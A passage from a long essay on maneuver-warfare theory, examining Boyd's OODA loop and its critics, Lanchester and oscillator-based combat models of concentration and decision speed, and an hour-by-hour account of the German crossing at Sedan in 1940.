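The defender might also choose a response that still works after the attackers move. If the attackers' fuel has to cross one of three bridges, the defender could stop it by destroying all three, without knowing where the tanks are. It would lose valuable bridges in doing so.

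### "The shorter loop always wins"

INFORMS gives this sentence as the usual oversimplification of Boyd, and adds that he knew making bad decisions quickly was no advantage. In his slides he did recommend a faster tempo "in order to win", but he put so many conditions on speed that the short version is bad advice.

Boyd named four qualities that a force needs: variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative. Harmony means that separate efforts fit together, and initiative means that people act without being told. He wrote that variety and rapidity without the other two lead to confusion, disorder and "ultimately to chaos" within the force itself. Similarly, a company that launches a new product every month from teams that don't talk to each other can exhaust its own salespeople before it hurts any competitor.

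Boyd also argued that a blitzkrieg is vulnerable when the enemy makes the attacker shift its main effort again and again, because it is then hard to keep up a fast tempo and hold the force together. A defender can exploit this by positioning reserves so that the attacker has to change direction repeatedly, even if no single reserve is strong enough to stop the attack.

A higher tempo is also not always the right choice. Price gives the example of an insurgent who keeps the initiative while acting more slowly than the army hunting him, and cites a U.S. joint planning manual, according to which a slower pace may sometimes be an advantage. Price also quotes Frans Osinga, a Dutch officer who wrote a book on Boyd, on the need to dispel the notion that "superior speed in command and control is the essence of the idea".

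The short version of the OODA loop still matters because organizations have acted on it. According to Price, the loop underpins the network the U.S. military plans to use to connect its services.

### Four meanings of speed

Arguments about Boyd often go wrong because people use "speed" for four different things.

| Kind of speed | What to measure | Why it may gain little |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Time from an event until the response takes effect | The response may be wrong |
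| Decision rate | Decisions per hour or day | Nobody may have time to carry them out |
| Movement | Distance covered per hour or day | The enemy may know the destination |
| Rate of change in the situation | How often the enemy needs a different response | One response may suit every case |

A headquarters that issues a new order every hour has a high decision rate, but if its regiments need five hours to carry out an order, each will receive several new ones before finishing the first. The headquarters is then changing the situation faster than its own troops can respond, which is what Boyd wanted to do to the enemy.

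An armored column that covers 60 kilometers a day on the only good road is fast, but the defender can plan for it. A stationary force can change the situation more than the column does, for example by jamming the defender's radios or opening a second attack. Boyd's 1976 message was about handling rapid change, and the three other kinds of speed help mainly when they produce it.

A business example in Richards and Rivera shows the difference. In 1981 Yamaha announced that it would overtake Honda as the world's largest motorcycle maker. Over the next eighteen months Honda introduced 113 new models, about one every five days, while Yamaha introduced 37, about one every fifteen. Yamaha gave up. Honda's managers didn't need to think faster than Yamaha's to do this, but Yamaha's dealers kept facing a market that had already changed. Honda was also the larger firm, which may explain part of the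 result.

### Storr's objection and the replies

Jim Storr, a former British Army officer and military writer, took the loop literally and asked how long it would take a division of well over 10,000 soldiers to complete it. If the division observed, oriented, decided and acted strictly in sequence, one turn would take a day or more. It could not respond to anything new until it began observing again, so an enemy who struck just after a turn began would meet no response until the next one.

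Real divisions react much faster than that. Storr argued that they must therefore observe and act continuously, not one after the other, and concluded that "there is no OODA loop". If he was right, an attacker can't get inside one, and advice to complete the cycle faster than the enemy rests on a process that armies don't follow.

The objection defeats the literal loop, but it weakens the tempo argument less than it may seem to, because a continuous process can still have a delay. Water flows through a shower continuously, but if the boiler is far away, a turn of the tap may take twenty seconds to change the water the person underneath feels. If someone in the cellar changes the temperature every ten seconds, the person showering will keep adjusting to water that has already gone. Storr's own point that divisions react faster than a literal loop would allow implies that they still take some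 time to react, and an attacker could act faster than that.

Richards and Osinga reply that Boyd never meant a loop in which each step must finish before the next begins. His 1995 diagram supports them, because its feedback arrows run while other things are happening and implicit guidance lets orientation drive action without a separate decision. On that reading, Storr's conclusion that observation and action are continuous is close to Boyd's diagram. Richards and Rivera blame military doctrine for reducing the diagram to four consecutive steps and losing the orientation that drives them.

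The reply works for the 1995 diagram, but not for everything before it. On the same blog, Richards concedes that Boyd was still describing a linear process in 1989 and saw the limits of the simple circle only when he began to draw the loop in the early 1990s. Richards's 1989 briefing for the aircraft maker Lockheed showed the loop as four words in a cycle. So anyone who learned the loop from Boyd's talks in the 1980s had good reason to think of it as a sequence, and Storr was criticizing something Boyd had taught.

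If the loop has no beginning and no end, "getting inside" it can no longer mean finishing first. For Osinga, it means to create an initial advantage and "prevent the opponent from compensating for it", a definition Richards considers as good as any he has seen. In the terms used earlier, this means keeping the defender's countermeasures from taking effect, by being quick, misleading the defender or cutting its telephone lines. The definition is sensible but broad. Like Liddell Hart's indirect approach, it would also cover a slow blockade.

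### The charge of vagueness

Hankins argues that the OODA loop is so vague that both admirers and critics can find what they want in it. He considers it a correct but largely unoriginal description of ordinary learning and decision making.

Boyd's supporters could answer that his claims about harmony, implicit communication and mismatched pictures are more specific than that. This seems fair for the slides on organizations, but it is less convincing for the general claim that the winner was inside the loser's loop, because people can say that about almost any winner. Larry Kummer, a blogger on military affairs, made this complaint in August 2025 on the same site that carries Richards and Rivera. He wrote that much of the German delay on D-Day came from a bizarre command structure, in which the request to release the tanks had to go to Hitler, who got the news only around noon. Kummer may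 underrate the Allied deception, but one could describe the whole morning without mentioning a loop.

Boyd made the problem worse when he listed the signs of success in maneuver as confusion and disorder, frequent envelopments, high prisoner counts, and any other phenomenon that suggests an "inability to adapt to change". Armies that have run out of men and shells show most of these signs too. His list of blitzkriegs, which Richards reproduces, is more candid than Liddell Hart's use of history because it includes five failures alongside twelve successes. But it gives only places, dates and results, not how long either side took to respond, so a reader can't check whether the winners were the ones who changed the situation faster than their enemies could.

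A fair test of Boyd's claim would use the losing side's headquarters logs, which often show when a report came in, when an order went out and when the troops moved. If Boyd is right, a defender facing changes that come faster than it can react should take longer and longer to respond, perhaps six hours, then eight, then eleven. More of its orders should concern places the enemy has already left, and neighboring units should begin to contradict one another. This should happen while the defender still has most of its troops and ammunition.

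It would be evidence against the theory if such defenders usually stayed six hours behind and kept working together until heavy losses broke them, or if, among forces of similar strength, defenders facing rapid changes lost coordination no more often than those with time to respond. Either result would suggest that tempo is a useful advantage, like having more trucks, and that armies collapse for other reasons.

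## Mathematical models of concentration and speed

Mathematical models can be used to calculate how much an attacker gains if it catches parts of the defender's force separately, and how fast it must be to do so. They can't be used to test whether fast attackers really make defenders collapse, because the modeler decides what effect speed has. Headquarters logs could provide evidence on that question.

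### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known model of combat in 1916. In it, every unit can see and shoot at every enemy unit, so a side's losses per day are proportional to the number of enemies still firing. Write A for the number of attackers and D for the number of defenders, and suppose that each unit on either side removes 0.1 enemy units a day. Then

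dA/dt = −0.1 D

dD/dt = −0.1 A

If 1,000 attackers meet 500 defenders, the defenders at first lose 100 units a day and the attackers 50. The gap then widens, because the defending force shrinks faster and so fires less. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves A dA = D dD, so A² − D² stays constant.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives this derivation and defines a side's fighting strength as its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. In one of MacKay's examples, a force with half the enemy's numbers and three times its effectiveness loses, since it would need four times the effectiveness to draw.

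Now suppose the defender also has 1,000 units, with 500 at the point of attack and 500 in reserve. If all of them fight together from the start, A² − D² is zero. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) covers this case, in which both sides shrink exponentially toward zero and neither wins. Each would have about 500 units left after a week and 135 after twenty days.

If the attacker instead fights the two halves in turn, A² after the first fight is 1,000² − 500² = 750,000, so about 866 attackers remain. After the second, A² is 750,000 − 500² = 500,000, and about 707 remain. The attacker has destroyed a force as large as its own and kept 71 percent of its troops, without better weapons.

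The more pieces the defender is split into, the better the attacker does. If the attacker could take on ten groups of 100, one after another, about 949 attackers would survive. In this model, splitting the enemy into parts that don't cooperate, as Boyd aimed to do, therefore helps the attacker a great deal even if nobody panics. Better defenders can offset some of this advantage, but a defender split into two separate halves would need units twice as effective as the attacker's to fight to a draw.

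### A reserve on the road

Most defenders would send the reserve before the first half was gone. If it arrives after two days, about 919 attackers and 309 front-line defenders remain, and the reserve raises the defenders to 809. The attacker still wins, but only about 437 of its units survive.

With these numbers, the square of the number of surviving attackers equals 1,000 times the number of defenders lost before the reserve arrives. The first fight takes about 5.5 days, so the results are:

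| Reserve arrives after | Front-line defenders left | Attackers who survive the whole battle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 500 | 0 |
| 1 day | 402 | 313 |
| 2 days | 309 | 437 |
| 3 days | 218 | 531 |
| 4 days | 130 | 608 |
| 5 days | 43 | 676 |
| 5.5 days or more | 0 | 707 |

The first day of delay to the reserve saves 313 attackers, and the fifth saves 68. Delay beyond 5.5 days saves none, so an attacker who holds up the reserve for three weeks ends with the same 707 units as one who holds it up for six days. In this model, extra speed does not help an attacker who can already finish the first fight before the reserve arrives.

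Real attackers would still want extra speed because they rarely know when the reserve will arrive. If it could come on any day from the fourth to the eighth, finishing in three days is safer than finishing in five and a half. A more intense fight also helps the side that is ahead. If every unit on both sides fired twice as fast, the first fight would take less than three days, and a reserve arriving on the second day would leave the attacker with 608 survivors instead of 437.

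### Where the square law breaks down

Under the square law, fighting strength is proportional to the square of numbers, and this is the only reason an attacker gains by fighting the defender's halves one at a time. When troops fire into an area without seeing their targets, a bigger force gives the enemy more to hit, and MacKay shows that fighting strength is then proportional to numbers, not to their square. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the square law to direct fire, and linear laws to ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire.

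Under the linear law, 1,000 attackers who meet 500 defenders and then another 500 have no one left, just as if they had met all 1,000 at once. So a defender can remove much of the attacker's benefit from concentration by hiding and spreading out. MacKay suggests placing tanks in dispersed and disguised positions, such as the edge of a wood, but adds that they must be able to regroup quickly if the enemy learns where they are.

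The evidence for the square law is also weak. MacKay says it fits the data from Kursk and the Ardennes, two large Second World War battles, rather badly. This doesn't surprise him, since accurate figures are hard to collect during the constant slaughter that the model describes, and good figures usually come from a series of small engagements.

Other researchers have fitted the exponents to data and found that they vary enormously. One analysis of a range of battles, which MacKay reports, implies that fighting strength grows with numbers to the power of 0.7. With that exponent, the defender in the example would do better by fighting in two halves, and about 123 defenders would survive. That result is probably a poor guide to tactics, because a fit to whole battles counts troops who waited along with troops who fought. But it shows how much the case for concentration depends on an exponent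 that historians can't determine precisely.

Lanchester had air combat in mind, so aircraft should be a favorable case for his law. In *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014) tested it on several air campaigns and found that the fighting didn't follow it. They also found that attack and defense behaved differently, whereas Lanchester's equations treat the two sides alike.

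Lanchester's model also leaves out surrender. In 1796 Napoleon had 38,000 troops in Italy against 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians, a campaign that *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) cites as a classic case of beating an army in parts. If the two allied armies had been equal in size and had each fought him separately to the last man, he would have had about 9,600 soldiers left under the square law. The Piedmontese surrendered long before that point, so he could turn on the Austrians. When armies give up early, a divided enemy can be defeated with fewer losses than the equations imply. Boyd claimed that speed makes armies give up earlier, but Lanchester's model can't test this.

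### The race condition

The reserve example is a race, which the attacker wins if F is less than R. With R split into its parts, the condition is:

F < T(notice) + T(identify) + T(decide) + T(act)

In the example, F, the length of the first fight, is 5.5 days. Suppose the defender takes half a day to notice the attack, a day to recognize it as the main one, half a day to decide, and two and a half days to bring up the reserve. R is then 4.5 days, and the reserve arrives a day before the first fight would have ended. Either side can change these times.

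| Time | At first | How the attacker can change it | How the defender can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive result | 5.5 days | Mass 2,000 units at the point of attack: 2.6 days | Hide and disperse so that both sides hit half as often: 11 days |
| Notice | 0.5 days | Hide the preparations: 1 day | Put sentries farther out: 0.2 days |
| Identify | 1 day | Stage a feint: 2.5 days | Check with a second source of information: 0.5 days |
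| Decide | 0.5 days | Cut off the headquarters: 1.5 days | Give standing orders: almost none |
| Act | 2.5 days | Block the roads: 5 days | Station the reserve closer: 1 day |

If the defender changes nothing, massing more units, staging the feint or blocking the roads would each be enough for the attacker to win the race. Hiding the preparations would raise R only to 5 days, and cutting off the headquarters would raise it to 5.5, roughly a tie, but doing both would raise it to 6. However, the defender may have made several changes months before, when there was no hurry, and the attacker then has to overcome all of them at once.

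Lu, Ma and Wang (2022), in *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, give a lower limit for the time each step of the loop takes. Every step includes the time needed to pass on information. The second step adds the time to form a judgment, the third the time to deploy, and the fourth the time to engage. If passing on information takes 15 minutes at each step, judgment 2 hours, deployment 10 hours and engagement 5 hours, the whole loop takes at least 18 hours. A computer that made the judgment instantly would cut this minimum only to 16 hours, because the other tasks would take as long as before. An attacker who delayed every message by 3 hours 45 minutes would raise it from 18 hours to 33, because the delay occurs in all four steps. Lu and colleagues set the times in their simulated tank battle by hand, so their formula describes how delays add up but doesn't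 estimate how long real delays last.

The defender can respond in less than the sum of the four times by overlapping the steps, which Storr thought real divisions do anyway. A reserve that sets off for a central crossroads at the first alarm, before anyone knows where the main attack is, has done part of its march by the time headquarters decides where to send it.

The result also depends on what counts as "decisive". If the attacker needs 600 surviving units to go on and take the capital, it doesn't have to finish the first fight before the reserve arrives. Delaying the reserve for just under four days is enough, as the table of survivors shows. If it needs 800, no amount of speed would help, because it would have too few survivors even if the reserve never arrived in time.

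### Reserves and feints on a network

Lanchester's model gives each force no internal structure. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (Kalloniatis, Hoek and colleagues, 2021) divides each side into units joined by two kinds of link. One kind determines who shoots at whom, and the other lets a side move strength between its own units.

In the simplest case, two Blue units fight two Red units that have two more Red units behind them. Each Blue unit starts with a strength of 0.5 and each Red unit with 0.4, and Blue removes enemies at a rate of 1. When Red's rate is 0.91, its front units die before enough strength reaches them from the reserves, and the reserves are left with nobody to reinforce. When Red's rate is 0.92, the reserves arrive in time and Red wins. A change of about 1 percent in firepower reverses the outcome, so the winner of a close fight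 is hard to predict.

Kalloniatis and colleagues then gave each side 50 units of equal strength but made Red's weapons only half as effective as Blue's. With random links on both sides, Blue won. A program moved Red's links at random, one at a time, about 100,000 times, and kept each change that improved Red's result. With the resulting links, Red won despite its worse weapons.

The program won in different ways depending on how much weight it put on saving Red's troops. At a high weight, Red massed its fire on a few Blue units, usually ones with little support. Below about 70 percent, Red attacked the whole Blue force and used some units that each engaged more than ten enemies at once with no support from behind. Kalloniatis and colleagues read these units as something like feints, because they draw fire away from the rest of Red's force.

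Concentration and feints emerged in the model without being programmed, so it supports the maneuver school's advice better than a story about a clever general does. But only Red could rearrange its links. Blue kept its initial random network while Red tried 100,000 improvements. The result therefore shows what a weaker side can gain by organizing itself against an enemy that never changes, not against a defender who reshapes the contest.

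### Decision cycles as clock hands

None of the models so far includes thinking. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) presents the Lanchester-Kuramoto-Sakaguchi model. It combines Lanchester's equations with Yoshiki Kuramoto's model of how oscillators synchronize, which Hidetsugu Sakaguchi extended.

Picture each decision maker as a clock with one hand that goes round through observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The hand's position is its phase, which stands for the decision maker's current state. Its natural frequency is the speed at which it would turn alone, or how fast that person decides. Two kinds of pull change this speed:

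- Internal coupling pulls the hand toward those of colleagues and stands for coordination. With strong coupling, everyone in a headquarters reaches the same step at about the same time.
- Cross-coupling pulls the hand toward a position some way ahead of the opponent's hand. This stands for attention to the enemy, and the distance ahead is the lead that the side is aiming for.

Ahern and colleagues then multiply each side's firepower by an organizational factor:

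Ω = O × (1 + sin Δ) / 2

Δ is the angle by which the side's average hand leads the enemy's. O measures how closely the side's hands align, from 0 when they are spread evenly round the clock to 1 when they all point the same way.

If both sides are perfectly coordinated and level, each has a factor of 0.5. If one leads by 30 degrees, the sine is 0.5, so its factor rises to 0.75 and the other's falls to 0.25. Under the square law, three times the effectiveness is equivalent to about 1.7 times the numbers, so 1,000 troops with a steady 30-degree lead would match about 1,700. But if the leading side's coordination, O, were only 0.3, its factor would be 0.225, below its opponent's 0.25. This is consistent with Boyd's insistence on harmony as well as rapidity.

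The formula assumes that being ahead in the cycle makes troops more deadly, so the simulations can show what follows from Boyd's reasoning but not whether it is right.

### An early lead, and too much attention to the enemy

In the main simulation, each side had 21 decision makers and 2,100 troops, with equally good weapons. Blue was a hierarchy of one leader, four deputies and sixteen subordinates, joined by 20 links. In Red, any two decision makers had a 40 percent chance of a link, which gives about 84 links on average. To keep the contest even, Ahern and colleagues made Blue's links sixteen times as strong. By chance, Red's decision makers were slightly faster, with an average speed of 0.551 against Blue's 0.503.

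Ahern and colleagues varied how far ahead of the other each side tried to be. Red won over a wider range of settings than Blue, which they attributed to Red's better-connected network. Blue could also win, for example when it aimed for a lead of 45 degrees and Red aimed for 30.

When both sides aimed for 90 degrees, neither could hold a lead. Red's hands slowly lapped Blue's, so the advantage passed back and forth, but Red won because it was ahead first. At these speeds a full lap takes about 130 units of the model's time, so Red leads for the first 65. By rough arithmetic, Blue loses about a quarter of its troops in that period and Red about a twentieth. Blue then takes the lead, but has fewer troops left to exploit it. After a full lap, Red is still the larger force.

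A temporary lead can still decide the fight, which is the best argument for speed in any of these models. That argument depends on losses being permanent, though. An early lead is worth much less if the defender can replace its losses during the next cycle or if the first strike hits unimportant targets.

In one version, a side that lost troops also lost some of its ability to keep track of the enemy, which favored Red further. In one run, Blue stayed narrowly ahead until about time 700, but Red's decision makers were better coordinated from about time 300, and Red overtook Blue and soon destroyed it. For some of Red's settings, Blue could no longer win, whatever lead it aimed for.

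In the opposite version, a side that lost troops concentrated harder on getting ahead of the enemy. With a tenth of its troops left, a side pulled toward the enemy about ten times as hard as at the start, while the pull between colleagues stayed the same. The two sides became nearly equal, and many fights ended in stalemate. But when both aimed for 90 degrees, Red pulled so hard toward Blue's cycle that its decision makers fell out of step with one another around time 700. O dropped close to zero, and Red's firepower fell with it.

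A company does something similar when it is losing customers and each department responds to a competitor's latest price cut in its own way. Each response may be quick, but the sales staff no longer know what they are selling. By analogy, a defender under a fast attack may do itself more harm by reacting to every move than by responding to only a few, late but in coordination.

### Bringing up reserves against a concentrated attacker

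Ahern and colleagues also tested fights in which the sides had to move reserves. In one, each side had most of its strength at the far end of its network. The reserves came forward slowly when coordination was weak and quickly when it was very strong, but very strong coordination also slowed the people at the front to the pace of those behind, and they lost their lead over the enemy. When Red had no internal coordination, Blue did best with a coupling of about 0.6, and Blue began to lose when its coupling rose above 1.

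A second case resembles a breakthrough more closely. Both sides had 13,750 troops. Red massed them in five groups of 2,750, while Blue had 500 facing each group and 250 at each of 45 other places, so Red outnumbered Blue by 5.5 to 1 wherever they met. With enough coordination, Blue could bring up its reserves and win, even with slightly less effective weapons. Blue would also always have won with much better weapons.

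Raising the rate at which Blue could move its reserves from 1 to 5, 10 and then 15 didn't clearly widen the range of settings in which it won, so extra speed was of limited use here as well, this time to the defender. The example favored Blue in that Red could not shift troops between its groups and didn't try to get ahead in the decision cycle.

### Lapping the opponent

*Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties* (McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues, 2022) uses the same clock hands to represent decision cycles in a model where both sides can also recruit. Faster decisions let Blue survive with more than half its resources even when Blue did less damage than Red, though Blue also recruited faster and Red made no attempt to get ahead in the decision cycle.

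The faster side could hold a steady position just ahead of the slower one only while the difference in their decision speeds was below a limit set by how closely the sides followed each other. Beyond that limit, it repeatedly lapped its opponent, and its advantage came and went.

Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, modeled two opposing groups, Blue and Red, and a third group, Green, that doesn't try to get ahead of anyone. When Blue tried to stay too far ahead of Red, Green ended up ahead of Blue. An attacker that faces several defenders might get ahead of one while giving the others an opening.

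Kalloniatis is an author of all four papers on networks and decision cycles, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The networks are invented, the random choices don't come from any real headquarters, and the time units don't correspond to hours or days. None of these models is fitted to battles. McLennan-Smith and colleagues call validation a challenge for all models of this kind, including their own. Like Lanchester's original, the equations are also deterministic, so the same starting numbers always produce the same winner, with no lucky shots or lost orders. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) describes this as a possible limit on how well such models can represent complex fighting.

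The clock-hand models have a further problem when applied to AI. A hand exactly one lap ahead points in the same direction as a hand that is level, so the formula gives it no advantage. If one side decided a thousand times as fast as the other, its lead would go round so quickly that the sine would average out to about zero, and both sides would fight with a factor of about 0.5. The faster side would get almost no benefit, which is very unlikely to be right. The models may be useful for comparing two human headquarters of roughly similar speed, but they can't predict what happens when one side is far faster than people.

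## Campaign histories from 1918 to 1991

Real campaigns include the panic, blocked roads and lost orders that combat equations leave out. Liddell Hart believed that past campaigns had settled the argument in favor of the indirect approach. In his survey of 280 campaigns, only six produced a decisive result through a direct approach to the enemy's main army.

### Liddell Hart's 280 campaigns

*The Mind in War* (1929), The Spectator's review of the first version of Liddell Hart's book, attributes two of the six victories to Alexander the Great, two to Napoleon (Friedland and Wagram), and two to the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke (Sadowa and Sedan). Liddell Hart treated all six as exceptions. Alexander had a superb army, Napoleon suffered terrible losses, and Moltke faced hesitant opponents.

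The retired U.S. Air Force colonel Phillip Meilinger, in *Basil H. Liddell Hart*, objects that the survey blurs the levels of war. Liddell Hart credited some commanders with an indirect approach for where a whole expedition landed, others for the route an army took, and others for a flank attack on the day of battle. This makes an indirect approach very easy to find. If a campaign had an even chance of including something indirect at each of those levels, about 88 percent of campaigns would qualify by luck alone.

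Liddell Hart also chose the labels when he already knew who had won, and others label the same battles differently. He counted Napoleon's victory at Austerlitz as indirect, but *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France* (Jennings, 2024), a paper for the U.S. Army's professional association, uses it as an example of a thrust through the enemy's center, which the paper contrasts with the indirect approach. Liddell Hart counted Moltke's victory at Sedan as direct, though the Prussians won it by surrounding the French army.

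Most seriously, the count leaves out indirect approaches that failed. Suppose generals tried 250 indirect approaches and 30 direct ones, and 50 of the indirect and 6 of the direct ones brought a decision. Both methods would have worked 20 percent of the time, yet 89 percent of the decisive victories would be indirect. The Allied landing at Gallipoli in 1915 was an indirect approach that ended in evacuation. Liddell Hart held that it would have done far better with more support from London, but he made no such allowance for direct attacks that failed for lack of support.

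An hour-by-hour account of a single campaign can show whether speed had the effect the theory claims, though it can't replace the missing count. Historians can time both sides' actions this closely for France in 1940.

### France, 1940: the plan and the weak point

In September 1939 Hitler demanded an attack in the West, but the German army had no plan for one, as Rothbrust (1988) recounts in *The Cut of the Scythe*. Early drafts put the main effort in Belgium, where the Allies expected it. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying part of the plan came down in Belgium. Hitler then adopted a plan that came largely from General Erich von Manstein. It sent most of the tanks farther south, through the hilly, forested Ardennes, across the river Meuse at Sedan, and on to the Channel behind the Allied armies.

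The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, planned to move his best troops into Belgium and the Netherlands as soon as the Germans attacked, and did so on 10 May. According to a paper published by the French Army (2019), this left France without a significant reserve if the main German attack came farther south.

French planners also thought they would have time. They expected the Germans to need well over a week from the start of an offensive to bring up enough infantry and heavy artillery to fight their way across the Meuse. Franz Halder, the chief of the German army staff, had thought a proper crossing possible only on the ninth or tenth day. General Heinz Guderian, whose tank corps was heading for Sedan, used dive bombers in place of most of the heavy artillery and crossed on the fourth. In 1938 the French general André-Gaston Prételat had held exercises on an attack through the Ardennes.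 His colleagues accused him of pessimism, but his estimate of how long the Germans would need turned out to be off by only three hours.

Sedan was the weakest sector of the French front, for reasons that had nothing to do with German speed. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, an extract from the German officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, lists them. The division there consisted mainly of reservists over thirty, who had spent the winter pouring concrete instead of training. It had received 422 mines, but almost none were in the ground. Many bunkers lacked shutters for their gun ports, and a 1.5-kilometer stretch of river had no bunker at all. In March a visiting member of parliament reported that the defenses were rudimentary. The army commander, Charles Huntziger, replied that he saw no urgent measures to take.

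The Germans knew about weaknesses at Sedan that Huntziger did not want to acknowledge. Aerial photographs had seemed to show a slope full of huge bunkers, and several German generals wanted to attack elsewhere. A specialist re-examined the photographs and found that most of the bunkers were still building sites. Guderian used this finding to keep the main effort at Sedan, and his men crossed the Meuse where the bunkers were missing.

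### Sedan hour by hour

German aircraft bombed Sedan for most of 13 May, and in the afternoon infantry crossed the Meuse in rubber boats. The table lists the two sides' decisions side by side. German clocks ran an hour ahead of French ones that month, and historians don't always specify which time they use, so some intervals between decisions may be off by an hour.

| 1940 | German side | French side |
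|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 16:00 | Leading troops approach the Meuse | 3rd Armored Division gets orders to move 60 km toward the front |
| 13 May, 16:00 | Infantry begins to cross at Sedan | |
| 13 May, 19:00 | Infantry is 2.5 km beyond the river | General Lafontaine receives two regiments and two tank battalions for a counterattack |
| 13 May, 23:00 | Bridge is ready and tanks start to cross | |
| 14 May, 04:00 | | Lafontaine orders the counterattack |
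| 14 May, 06:00 | | The last of 3rd Armored arrives |
| 14 May, afternoon | Two tank divisions turn west, and one reports its tanks out of fuel and ammunition | 3rd Armored is ready at 17:30, then General Flavigny cancels its attack |
| 15 May | The tanks drive on westward | Flavigny gets new orders at 08:30 and cancels again at 18:15 |
| 17 May | Guderian's superior orders him to halt | Charles de Gaulle's tanks attack and fail |
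| 20 May | Guderian reaches the Channel | |

Only Lafontaine's counterattack might have met German infantry without tanks. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, blames his nine-hour delay in ordering it for the missed chance. By morning German tanks were across the river, and they inflicted heavy losses on the first French tank battalion they met.

Much of Lafontaine's division had already fled. On the evening of 13 May a rumor that German tanks were near spread among the gunners around the village of Bulson, and they abandoned their positions. Frieser and the American historian Robert Doughty both describe this panic, which began before any German tank had crossed the Meuse.

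The larger counterattack, with about three hundred tanks, is harder to explain by German speed. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Second Army Attempts an Operational Counterattack*, Flavigny told the commander of the 3rd Armored Division at 05:00 on 14 May to attack that morning. The commander asked for another day because refueling alone would take five or six hours. The commander's order reached his own headquarters three or four hours later and did not reach all units until 13:00. The division was ready at 17:30.

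It was an excellent moment to attack. Guderian had turned two of his three tank divisions west, the third had not come up, and a single infantry regiment held most of the southern side of the bridgehead. The French reaction time, R, was about 25 hours from the crossing, and the French still had an opening. But all day Flavigny had been meeting fleeing soldiers who told him of hundreds or thousands of German tanks. He called off the attack and scattered his own tanks along twenty kilometers of front, one heavy and two light to each road. When he tried to collect them the next day, some commanders didn't know where their vehicles were.

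Two tank companies never heard of the second cancellation and attacked alone. German shells bounced off most of their armor, and they lost two tanks before turning back when they noticed that nobody was following. This suggests that a full attack would have hurt the Germans badly. It is less certain that it would have stopped them, because Guderian could have turned some of his tanks around.

The delays were similar farther north, where Erwin Rommel's division had also crossed the river. The French 1st Armored Division was 40 kilometers away on 13 May. Its superiors hesitated because they still didn't know where the main attack was, and the division didn't set off until 13:00 the next day, on roads full of refugees. According to Weapons and Warfare, its commander had put the fuel trucks at the back of the column, so on 15 May it was still waiting to refuel. German tanks caught it and destroyed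 most of it.

These times allow a rough version of the test proposed earlier for Boyd's theory, which predicts that a defender under a high tempo will respond more and more slowly. Lafontaine took nine hours to issue an order, Flavigny's division needed about twelve to get ready on 14 May, and Flavigny gave up after ten on the 15th. These delays were long, but they didn't grow much. Much of the slowness also came from habits older than the attack. Doughty traces it to a doctrine of "methodical battle", in which senior officers controlled each step and units waited for one another. Heavy French tanks carried fuel for only about two hours in difficult terrain because their designers expected them to move at the pace of infantry.

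Boyd's account better explains the attack's psychological effects. The rumor at Bulson led gunners to abandon positions that nobody had attacked, and Flavigny broke up a strong division in response to an enemy that was mostly elsewhere. Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan* describes General Blanchard, commander of the First Army, gazing at a map while a corps commander begged him to act. France still had most of its troops and tanks when this happened.

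### Design, improvisation and luck

After the victory, German propaganda presented the campaign as the execution of a new method, the Blitzkrieg. Frieser (2022), in *Blitzkrieg-Legende*, first published in 1995, rejects this. The German leadership had expected battles lasting years and had planned its armaments accordingly. In a passage quoted by MilPub (2010), a military blog, Frieser attributes the unusual methods to an unusual task, reaching the Meuse in three days. Staff officers only later turned the experience into a system.

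Some of the German success was certainly planned. The Germans lured the best Allied armies into Belgium, rehearsed the Meuse crossing on the Moselle with live fire, and gave the tank group extra truck units that could carry 4,800 tons of supplies. Jennings credits those trucks with keeping Guderian supplied almost without interruption on his drive to the coast. However, some 41,000 vehicles shared four main routes through the Ardennes, which caused enormous traffic jams. Allied bombers could have done great damage there but hardly tried.

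The dash to the Channel was largely improvised. Guderian turned west on 14 May before the rest of his corps had secured the bridgehead. His superior, Ewald von Kleist, tried to halt him on 15 and 17 May because the lengthening flank looked vulnerable to counterattack. Guderian got permission for a "reconnaissance in force" and used it to continue the advance with his main body.

If the French had attacked that flank in strength, historians would probably regard Kleist as the prudent commander. Each halt order would have given the French about a day or more, and the Germans could not have known how little the French would do with it. On 16 May Winston Churchill asked Gamelin where his strategic reserve was, and Gamelin answered that there was none.

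The Germans were also lucky in their timing. On 10 May a French general ordered a fresh division into the line at Sedan, and the attack caught it and its neighbor while they were changing places.

Frieser's critics think he makes too much of the word "Blitzkrieg." Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* argues that the campaign's essential features, concentrated armor and air power used with surprise and speed, remain the same whatever people call them. That's true, but whether the Germans were following a Blitzkrieg doctrine affects what the victory proves. Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* holds that belief in a deliberate doctrine rests largely on Liddell Hart's unsupported claims and Guderian's self-serving memoir. If so, France 1940 shows that a fast attack on a weak sector can win, but it doesn't confirm a prediction by the theorists.

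The Germans halted their tanks again on 24 May, this time close to Dunkirk, and released them about two and a half days later. The causes included worn-out vehicles, marshy ground and worry about the southern flank. The pause helped the Allies organize a perimeter around the port, from which ships took about 338,000 soldiers to England. France signed an armistice on 22 June, six weeks after the attack began.

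### Operation Michael, 1918

The German army broke through the British line near Saint-Quentin in March 1918. On 21 March it fired about a million shells in five hours. Small groups of infantry then advanced in fog, bypassed the posts that resisted, and left them to the troops behind. This is the method of surfaces and gaps. The British Fifth Army held a long sector with few troops. It was supposed to defend in depth, but it had placed many men far forward and had barely started building its rear positions.

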